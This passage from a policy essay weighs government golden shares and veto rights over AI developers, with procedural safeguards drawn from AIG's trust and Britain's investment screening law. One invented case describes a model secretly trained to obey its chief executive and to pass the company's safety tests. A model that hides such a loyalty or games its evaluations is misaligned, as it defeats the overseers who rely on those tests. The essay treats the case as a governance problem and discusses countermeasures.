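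A veto over every large developer would weaken that protection. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that part-ownership would make officials decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support. The paper focuses on lost innovation, but its argument also applies to the concentration of power. A president who approved a friendly company's models in a week and delayed a critic's for six months could decide which company stayed at the frontier.

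### Control over what AI tells people

People use AI models, unlike steel, to learn about history, medicine and elections. The R Street Institute argues that a government with influence over an AI company could shape public knowledge. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, made the same point in June 2026 when he wrote that AI "will curate reality", in a post quoted in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026). He feared that a government could use an AI it owned to rewrite history, carry out mass surveillance of Americans and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour.

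Huddleston and DeHaven also worry about privacy. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and a government with a stake in the company might find a way to see conversations it couldn't otherwise obtain.

These writers mainly attack public ownership. A veto over relocating the head office would give a president very little influence over a chatbot's answers, but a veto over new models would give much more. While a company waited for consent to release a model, an official could ask it to make the model "more balanced" about the president's tax plan, without ordering any censorship. A user who asked about the plan might then get the government's figures first and its critics' figures only on request. No single answer would look like propaganda, and users couldn't compare it with the answer they would have got otherwise.

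The Chinese state already has a formal say over content at several internet companies through its 1% stakes. American companies have more legal protection because the First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech. But that protection is most useful when the government has issued an order or penalty that a company can challenge in court. A company that quietly changed its model to get the government's consent would have little reason to sue.

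The biased systems in Hadshar's scenario belong to companies, whose leaders could favour candidates or laws that suit them. AI's influence on opinion is therefore a concern whenever one person controls the answers, whether in a government or a company. Competition between several developers helps in both cases, provided that no single holder has a veto over all of them.

### Does a stake make the government depend on the company?

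In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share Senator Bernie Sanders's goals but reject his method. They argue that public ownership would make the government want AI companies to be as valuable as possible. The government might then relax regulation, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI where it works badly.

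Sanders and Schneier's main example is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They see little sign that this has made the companies greener, and argue instead that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. The example is suggestive, but Norway would depend on oil for tax revenue and jobs even if the fund sold all its oil shares.

Bernie Sanders's proposed dividend would strengthen the incentive they describe. His office estimates that a 5% annual payment from the $7 trillion fund would give every American more than $1,000. A politician might have to explain a smaller payment to voters just before an election.

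This argument applies much less to a golden share, which pays no dividend. With no dividends to lose, the government could more easily refuse a dangerous request, but it could also more easily refuse a request for a bad reason. It would still want tax revenue, jobs and a lead over China, so it wouldn't be completely independent of the companies.

American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that companies could also use a government representative on their board to lobby for rules that keep out new rivals. A golden share could create the same risk if it came with a board seat, as U.S. Steel's does. A large developer might welcome a veto that also applied to its competitors, because it could afford more lawyers and lobbyists to win consent than a startup could.

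Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics who consider public stakes bad for democracy overlook their civic benefits. Sanders and Schneier would instead pursue those benefits by taxing AI companies and having public institutions build their own models. They cite Apertus, a Swiss public model that performs worse than the leading commercial models but is far more transparent. A public model would give people an alternative to the companies' answers without giving ministers power over the companies. Ministers could still use it to promote the government's views if they controlled it directly.

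### Three invented cases

The following cases assume that an American president holds a golden share in a large AI developer. The company needs the president's consent to release a major new model, supply one to the armed forces or merge with another developer. As at U.S. Steel, the president has no deadline for deciding and doesn't have to give reasons.

**A hidden loyalty.** The chief executive has a small team train the next model to obey his secret instructions. The team can see the company's safety tests, so it also trains the model to pass them. The company reports the good results to the president and asks for permission to sell the model to the army.

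The president would probably consent, since nothing in the report looks wrong. The veto would work only if someone outside the team found the loyalty first. An engineer might report it, or independent auditors might insist on seeing the complete training records. The consent requirement has some value because it would give them a last chance to stop the sale. But the executive could keep using the model inside the company during the dispute, which the share wouldn't cover.

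Two proposed safeguards don't require a golden share. Davidson suggested on AXRP that companies separate the people who train a model from the people who test it, so that the trainers couldn't teach it to pass the tests. Forethought recommends that the army buy from several developers, so that one disloyal model couldn't control most of its weapons.

Suppose a company has finished a model that refuses to help anyone compile secret files on political opponents, but needs the government's consent to release it. Each week of delay costs the company $200 million. A White House adviser phones to say that consent would come faster if the government received a version without that refusal. Removing the refusal would cost about $5 million.

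The company has a strong financial reason to give in before the first week is over. It could refuse and tell the newspapers, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. But Anthropic could keep selling to other customers while it fought, and this company can't release its model to anybody. It also has no decision to challenge in court, because the president hasn't answered yet.

Here the golden share creates two of the dangers it was supposed to prevent. The president gets an AI system that will obey him where others would refuse, and nobody outside the government has the same version. He could have threatened the company's government contracts without a golden share, but that threat would have been weaker and probably easier to prove.

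In one hypothetical case, the two leading developers want to merge, and the third is at least a year behind. They say that a single company could spend more on safety and wouldn't have to rush. Forethought accepts that combining projects could reduce dangerous races and improve security. But it expects that outsiders would struggle to check a single leading developer, and that the government and army might come to depend on it for all their AI.

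The veto works best when two rival developers want to merge. They have to ask for approval, the president doesn't need a technical audit to see that they would stop competing, and a refusal preserves the competition. However, American competition authorities can already try to block a merger, and they have to persuade a court that it would harm competition. A golden share would be faster mainly because the president could block the merger without a court's agreement.

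The president might also approve a merger, because a single company is easier to control than two. He could consent on condition that his officials get early access to the merged company's best models. Several of Forethought's scenarios begin with a government combining AI development into one project.

### A simple comparison of the risks

A short calculation can show what people disagree about when they argue over these cases. It considers one presidential term and uses four probabilities:

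- c is the chance that the company attempts a seriously harmful act.
- b is the chance that the holder blocks it.
- s is the chance that the holder uses the veto to demand a seriously harmful act.
- d is the chance that the company complies.

The veto prevents harm with probability cb and causes harm with probability sd. If both kinds of harm are equally bad, the veto helps when cb is greater than sd. The two cases below use illustrative numbers, not estimates. In both cases, c is 4%, b is 50% and d is 60%, and only s differs.

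| | s = 5% | s = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from the company without the veto (c) | 4% | 4% |
| Risk the veto removes (cb) | 2% | 2% |
| Risk the veto adds (sd) | 3% | 1.2% |
| Total risk with the veto | 5% | 3.2% |
| Result | The veto does harm | The veto helps |

The totals ignore the small chance that both kinds of harm occur. With these numbers, the total is the same with or without the veto when s is about 3.3%. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI companies could still disagree about the golden share if one trusts presidents slightly more than the other.

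The result also depends on what the veto covers. If the company hides a model's loyalty well, b might be only 10%, so the veto would remove 0.4 percentage points of risk and do harm overall even if s were 2%. For an openly announced merger, b might be 90%. The veto would then remove 3.6 points and help even if s were 5%. A golden share limited to mergers might therefore be worth having even if one covering every new model was not. A narrower share would also give the president fewer occasions to demand something in return, which would reduce s.

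### What the calculation leaves out

The two harms may not be equally bad. If a president's misuse of AI did twice as much damage as a company's, the added risk in the second column would count as 2.4 points instead of 1.2, and the veto would do harm in both columns. Someone who thought a company coup would be harder to reverse could give that harm more weight instead.

The calculation also leaves out the power the state already has without a golden share. The government regulates AI companies and is a large customer of theirs. Porcaro (2026) points out in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that it can even take over a company's shares if it pays just compensation, and thinks it might be able to take Anthropic for much less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking. The calculation should therefore include only the risk and protection that a veto would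 add to these existing powers.

Suppose that without a veto, a president already had a 3% chance of making a harmful demand and the company a 40% chance of complying, for a risk of 1.2%. If a golden share raised those chances to 5% and 60%, the risk would rise to 3%. The share would then add 1.8 points of risk, slightly less than the 2 points of company harm it would prevent. But existing regulators might already block a fifth of the company's harmful acts. Raising that to half would prevent only 1.2 points of harm, and the veto would again do more harm than good. Opponents who point to the state's existing powers therefore partly weaken their own case, because those powers also make a president dangerous without a golden share.

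The four probabilities can affect one another. A president and a chief executive might want the same thing, such as a model that helps them both stay in power, in which case the president would not want to block it. A veto might also discourage executives from attempting something harmful, which would reduce c. Forethought suggests that many leaders would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity appeared. That is a good reason to put obstacles in an executive's way, but also a reason not to give a president a veto with no deadline.

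Less dramatic harms are also missing. A cautious holder might delay a model that would have helped doctors or found dangerous software faults, and nobody would blame the holder for the lost benefits. A golden share with a wide scope could cause such harm every year, even if neither the company nor the president ever attempted a coup.

The value of s also changes with each election. Suppose four out of five presidents have a 1% chance of demanding something seriously harmful, and the fifth has a 20% chance. The average is 4.8%, above the 3.3% at which the veto in the example breaks even. A permanent golden share would therefore do more harm than good, even though most of these presidents would use it safely.

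## Procedures that could limit political abuse

A government that wants a veto over an AI developer can write rules about who exercises it, on what grounds and for how long. Governments have tried many of these rules on other companies. Three independent trustees held the US government's controlling stake in the insurer AIG from 2009 to 2011, and British ministers have screened takeovers since January 2022 under a law with deadlines and published orders. Each rule can make a particular abuse harder to carry out or easier to prove, though no single rule would stop a determined president or minister.

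### An independent holder: AIG's trustees

The simplest way to keep electoral motives out of a decision is to give it to someone who isn't seeking election. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion to prevent its collapse. In return, AIG had to issue shares carrying about 78% of the votes, for the benefit of the US Treasury. The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions* gives conflicts of interest as a reason for putting those shares in a trust. Without the trust, either the government or the central bank would have controlled the world's largest insurer.

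The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) let three trustees vote the trust's AIG shares at their own discretion on almost everything, and they settled disagreements by majority. They could not work for the New York Fed, the Treasury or AIG, or have a parent, spouse or child who did. They elected AIG's directors but could not become directors, or elect anyone who had been a senior official at the Treasury or the New York Fed in the previous year. They also had to keep minutes and send the New York Fed a summary of their votes every quarter.

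The trustees still depended on the people who appointed them. The New York Fed could remove a trustee it reasonably judged untrustworthy or neglectful, and the trustees needed its approval to sell any shares. The Federal Reserve's board in Washington could end the trust by withdrawing its authorisation. When a trustee left, the Treasury recommended the replacement, according to a New York Fed press release. If only two trustees were available for an urgent vote and they disagreed, they had to follow the advice of the independent directors of AIG, the company they were overseeing.

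In January 2011 the trustees passed the shares to the Treasury, which sold them at a profit over the next two years. The trustees' duty to maximise the value of the shares made political pressure easier to resist, although the profit doesn't show whether they resisted it. If a congressman wanted an office kept open, they could point to the cost. Trustees with a veto over AI models would have no share price to guide them and would need written grounds instead.

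### The president's power to remove officials

Congress would struggle to create an independent holder for a golden share inside the US government today. In March 2025 Donald Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The statute allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump cited none of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

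In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissals. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected the FTC and similar agencies.

A commission that Congress told to block dangerous AI models would almost certainly fall under this rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. The commission in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would probably be vulnerable too, because it would vote its shares under instructions from Congress to protect the public, though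 its lawyers could argue that it only votes shares as any owner does.

The ruling leaves a few possibilities open, but a trust appointed by the Federal Reserve, like AIG's, is probably a weak one. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld protection from removal for the Federal Reserve's governors. But Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) describes this exception as narrow and based on the history of independent monetary policy, which has nothing to do with releasing AI models. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, quoted by Talking Points Memo, wrote that the exception was already in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*.

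An independent body that can investigate but can't veto anything is a more promising option. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that some offices have no executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress might therefore be able to protect an inspector who reads every veto file and publishes a report from dismissal by the president, though not the official who decides. The court did not decide whether presidents can directly remove "inferior officers", who work under a department head. A company could instead give a veto to private trustees, whom no president could dismiss, but the state would then have no veto.

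### Two bodies that must agree

The rule should require two bodies to agree to a refusal, so that one person's grudge or election campaign is less likely to decide the outcome. If a company instead needs both bodies' consent, either body can block the company on its own, and the company has to please two sets of officials.

A safeguard that relies on two bodies fails when both answer to the same person, as the Treasury and Commerce departments will when they take over the U.S. Steel veto. Congress can't simply make one of its own committees the second body, because in 1983 the Supreme Court rejected legislative vetoes over executive decisions.

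The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways to share power within an agency, including requiring a minimum attendance and more than a simple majority for decisions. Suppose a commission has five members, three from the president's party, and needs four votes to refuse consent. The president's allies would have to persuade at least one member from the other party. If the president fired both opposition members, the remaining three would be too few to refuse consent.

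That protects a company from a hostile president, but it doesn't protect the public when the president favors the company. A president who wanted a dangerous model released could fire two commissioners and leave their seats empty. The president could also replace them with people who belong to the other party in name only, although the Senate would have to confirm them.

### Grounds, reasons and deadlines in Britain

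Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 leaves decisions with a minister but regulates how the minister makes them. The part on orders, *Part 2 Remedies*, lets the minister block a takeover or impose conditions only after concluding that a risk to national security is more likely than not. The minister must also reasonably believe that the order is necessary and proportionate to that risk, and must first consider any arguments the companies make.

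A closed list of grounds, even a list of one, prevents a minister from openly using a security power to save a head office. But the Act doesn't define national security, so a minister can interpret the term broadly. The list for an AI veto could contain more specific grounds, such as substantial help with making biological weapons or attacking hospital computers.

Some AI risks are hard to put on such a list. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that several provisions of OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal AI regulation depend on the term "severe risk", which the proposal never defines. Experts also have no agreed way to measure how close an AI system is to escaping human control or improving itself. A holder could argue that almost any test result falls into categories like these.

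Publishing the reasons for a decision makes it harder to hide that the decision was political and gives a court something to examine. The British minister must explain an order to the companies and publish a summary of the reasons. The minister may leave out anything that would harm national security or commercial interests, and those exceptions could cover most of an AI company's test results. Khan suggests that AI companies that censor their own safety reports should give a regulator the full version in confidence. The holder of a veto could likewise give its full reasons in confidence to a judge and a legislative committee.

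Giving reasons also helps only if there is a decision to explain. The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) confirms that the government does not have to publish anything about a particular deal before a final order. A better rule would require it to publish every request and its outcome, including withdrawals.

A deadline stops a holder from blocking a plan by never answering. British ministers have 30 working days to decide after they "call in" a takeover for full assessment. They can add 45 more if they suspect a risk, and any further extension needs the buyer's agreement. Days spent waiting for information the government has demanded do not count.

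Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) reports that the government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, 15% more than the year before, and called in 60 deals. The government issued nine final orders, down from 17. Eight allowed the deal on conditions and one blocked it. Buyers linked to Britain were involved in five of the nine and buyers linked to China in three.

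The typical deal that ended in a final order took 122 working days from notification, or nearly six months, and would have taken 99 without the pauses. The minister responsible acknowledged that longer processing times were a concern. Officials appear to use the power sparingly, but the figures can't show whether politics influenced the nine orders.

The strongest kind of deadline treats silence as consent, as Belgium's did for its energy companies. Under the British Act, the minister must decide in time, but the rules on orders don't provide for a takeover to go ahead if the minister fails to. OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release a model if government testers missed their deadline, although those testers could not block a release in any case. Khan warns that such a check is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up. A company might also exploit the deadline by submitting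 several models at once or answering questions slowly. Pausing the deadline while answers are overdue would help, provided the holder can't prolong the pause by inventing new questions.

### Courts and legislators

Court review of security decisions is narrow in Britain and narrower still in the United States. A law on AI vetoes could go further and let judges ask whether the evidence supports the stated ground, in a closed hearing if necessary, without having to decide whether to release the model. If the holder claimed that the model could attack hospital computers, the judge would ask whether anyone had tested that and what happened.

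Court review could still fail because judges tend to trust the government on security, and because a company losing money each week may prefer a private deal to a lawsuit. It also does nothing about an unjustified consent, since the company that received it would not challenge it. A law could let a state attorney general or a rival sue instead, although rivals might sue mainly to delay a competitor.

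Prompt notice to the legislature brings in people who don't depend on the company's goodwill. But officials can treat it as a formality, as the Pentagon did when it sent identical letters about Anthropic. A useful notice would include the evidence and go to legislators with security clearance and expert staff.

In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material, complained in 2023 that ministers had kept these investment decisions outside its remit. A business committee with less access to secrets was mainly responsible for scrutinising them instead. Legislators who can't see the evidence can count orders and question delays, but they can't tell whether a minister exaggerated a threat.

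### Phone calls and side deals

In September 2025 a phone call from the Commerce Secretary was enough to stop U.S. Steel's plan for Granite City. A contact-logging rule would require the government and the company to each record every conversation about a pending request, with the date, the people involved and what each asked for. An inspector could compare the two logs, and the public could see them after a delay.

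AIG's trustees worked under a limited version of this rule. They had to document every significant action and promptly give the New York Fed copies of whatever AIG sent them as trustees. They did not have to record calls from politicians, the contacts that matter most here. People can evade any log by using private phones or sending a friend. Comparing both sides' logs reveals a contact that only one side left out, but not one that both agreed to omit. Protection and rewards for whistleblowers would make such an agreement riskier.

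A rule could allow the holder to attach only written conditions that address a listed ground. The holder could then require a developer to fix a security flaw before release, but not to build its next data centre in Ohio. A total ban on conditional consent would stop the holder from demanding jobs, donations or flattery in return for approval, but it would go too far. Eight of the nine British orders approved a deal on conditions, and without that option ministers would have had to block those deals or accept the risks.

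Companies may also make unsolicited offers. EP Group described its long list of promises about Royal Mail as voluntary, and an AI company could announce new jobs in an important state a week before the holder's decision. The rule should therefore forbid the holder from considering unrelated offers and make any resulting promise unenforceable. It would still be hard to prove that a friendly announcement influenced the outcome.

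### Keeping the veto away from a model's answers

A law could forbid the holder of a golden share from using its veto to change models' political output, though no golden share is publicly known to contain such a ban. The ban would have to distinguish between opinions and dangerous abilities, because a model's output can also include instructions for making a weapon. The holder could test whether a model gives effective help with a listed harm, but could not examine how it describes the president, a party or a war.

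The American doctrine of "unconstitutional conditions" already offers some help. Under it, the government can't grant a benefit on condition that the recipient gives up a constitutional right. *Tools of Statecraft* concludes that the U.S. Steel share doesn't raise this problem, because its terms don't appear to affect any such right. A demand that a chatbot praise a tax cut would be much more likely to raise it, since companies have free speech rights. Courts might still disagree about whether a model's answers count as the company's speech, so an explicit ban on such demands would be safer.

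A holder could evade the ban by calling unwelcome answers inaccurate or a threat to election security. Publishing the test questions would expose this, but it would also let companies train their models to pass. The holder could instead publish each set of questions after it stops using them.

### An end date, and the bills in Congress

If a veto expires unless the legislature renews it, each new parliament or Congress can review how the holder has used it. The AIG trust was due to end once the trustees had disposed of the shares. The Royal Mail share and some of the U.S. Steel vetoes have no end date. An expiry date can fail to limit abuse if legislators renew the veto routinely, or if the holder behaves well only in the months before a vote.

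Senator Jon Husted's *INVEST Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would require federal agencies to dispose of their stakes in private companies within eight years. It expressly covers golden shares, board seats and veto rights. If the bill had become law at the end of 2026, agencies would have had to dispose of existing stakes by the end of 2034, only about six months before the last of U.S. Steel's plant vetoes expires anyway. The bill also may not bind Trump, because it covers only investments "held by the Federal agency" and he has written that he holds the U.S. Steel share himself. His successor's lawyers might agree that it applies once the Treasury and Commerce departments take over the veto.

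Other proposals from 2026 would limit how officials acquire stakes. A defence bill filed in the Senate in June would give the Pentagon's investment office a dedicated account, initially $250 million, for stakes in critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026). The list of sectors does not include AI developers. The bill would also create an oversight board and require briefings, according to Washington Technology's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026).

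The Cato Institute (2026) objects that such limits reward the administration by giving its purchases a clearer legal basis. This risk is real, because a law that regulates a practice also permits it. Representative Warren Davidson's DPA Modernization Act would go further and write the government's power to take equity stakes into law, according to Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026). None of these proposals sets grounds or a deadline for using a veto that the government already holds.

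### What the safeguards cost

Procedures take time, and a dangerous model might cause harm before they are complete. British ministers can issue an interim order that freezes a deal while they assess it, if the freeze is necessary and proportionate. An AI law could allow an immediate pause of perhaps ten days, after which the holder would have to justify it to a judge. But a British interim order can forbid the recipient to reveal its contents, and a holder could misuse such secrecy to hide a political demand. At a minimum, the company should be free to disclose the order to a court and a legislative committee.

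According to Khan, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to reverse a release as well as block one. That would make a missed deadline less dangerous, because the government could still act afterwards. Reversal would not work for a model that people had already downloaded to their own computers.

An independent holder is also less accountable to voters. In *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court argued that when one elected president is responsible for a decision, voters know whom to blame and can vote for somebody else. It added that officials who are free of the president often serve Congress instead. Voters could not have removed AIG's trustees. Accountability is a good argument against giving trustees broad political choices. The argument is weaker for a narrow technical question, such as whether a model passed a published test, and when a president's veto is secret,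 because voters can't judge it.

Safeguards may also prevent some justified refusals, but a veto that blocks fewer harmful attempts can still be safer if it adds less risk of its own. In the earlier comparison, a veto that blocked half of a company's harmful attempts still raised the total risk from 4% to 5%. If safeguards slowed the holder so that it blocked only 40% of attempts, but cut the risk that the veto adds from 3% to 0.9%, the total would be 3.3% (4 − 1.6 + 0.9), below the 4% risk with no veto. These numbers are also invented.

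### A model release under all the safeguards

Imagine that an American developer wants to release a new model a few months before an election. A five-member commission can veto the release if four members vote to do so. It has 30 working days to decide and can extend the deadline once, by another 45, if it gives reasons. The law that created the veto will expire after four years unless Congress renews it.

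| Working day | What happens | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company submits the model, and the commission publishes the date | The deadline starts |
| 12 | In tests, the model breaks into a simulated hospital network in 12 of 40 attempts | Hospital attacks are a listed ground |
| 15 | A White House adviser tells the company that a new data centre in a swing state would help its request | Both sides must log the call |
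| 16 | The commission replies in writing that it can't consider the data centre | Ban on unrelated conditions |
| 28 | The commission extends the deadline | Published reasons |
| 40 | It votes 4–1 to refuse this version, and sends the evidence to a judge and two congressional committees | Shared decision; court review; notice to Congress |
| 60 | The company submits a safer version, which succeeds in 1 of 40 attempts | Conditions tied to the risk |
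| 75 | Fewer than four commissioners vote to refuse, so the company may release it | Silence counts as consent |

The process takes 15 weeks, so if each week of delay costs the company $200 million, it loses $3 billion. Part of the delay improves safety, but the company could reasonably complain if the commission had spent the first 12 days waiting for testers to become available.

The adviser's call is the hardest part to police, because the chief executive might leave it out of the log and quietly announce the data centre. But the adviser has much less power over the company than a president with sole control of the veto would. He can't grant a quick approval himself, or delay the model beyond day 75 without four votes, including at least one from the other party. The company therefore has less reason to do what he asks and more reason to report him.

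The procedure works much less well if the president wants the dangerous version released. On day 20 the president could fire the two opposition commissioners, which *Slaughter* probably allows. The remaining three could not refuse the model, and the company could release it on day 75. An inspector with no power to block anything could still publish the test results, which would at least warn hospitals to protect their networks before day 75.
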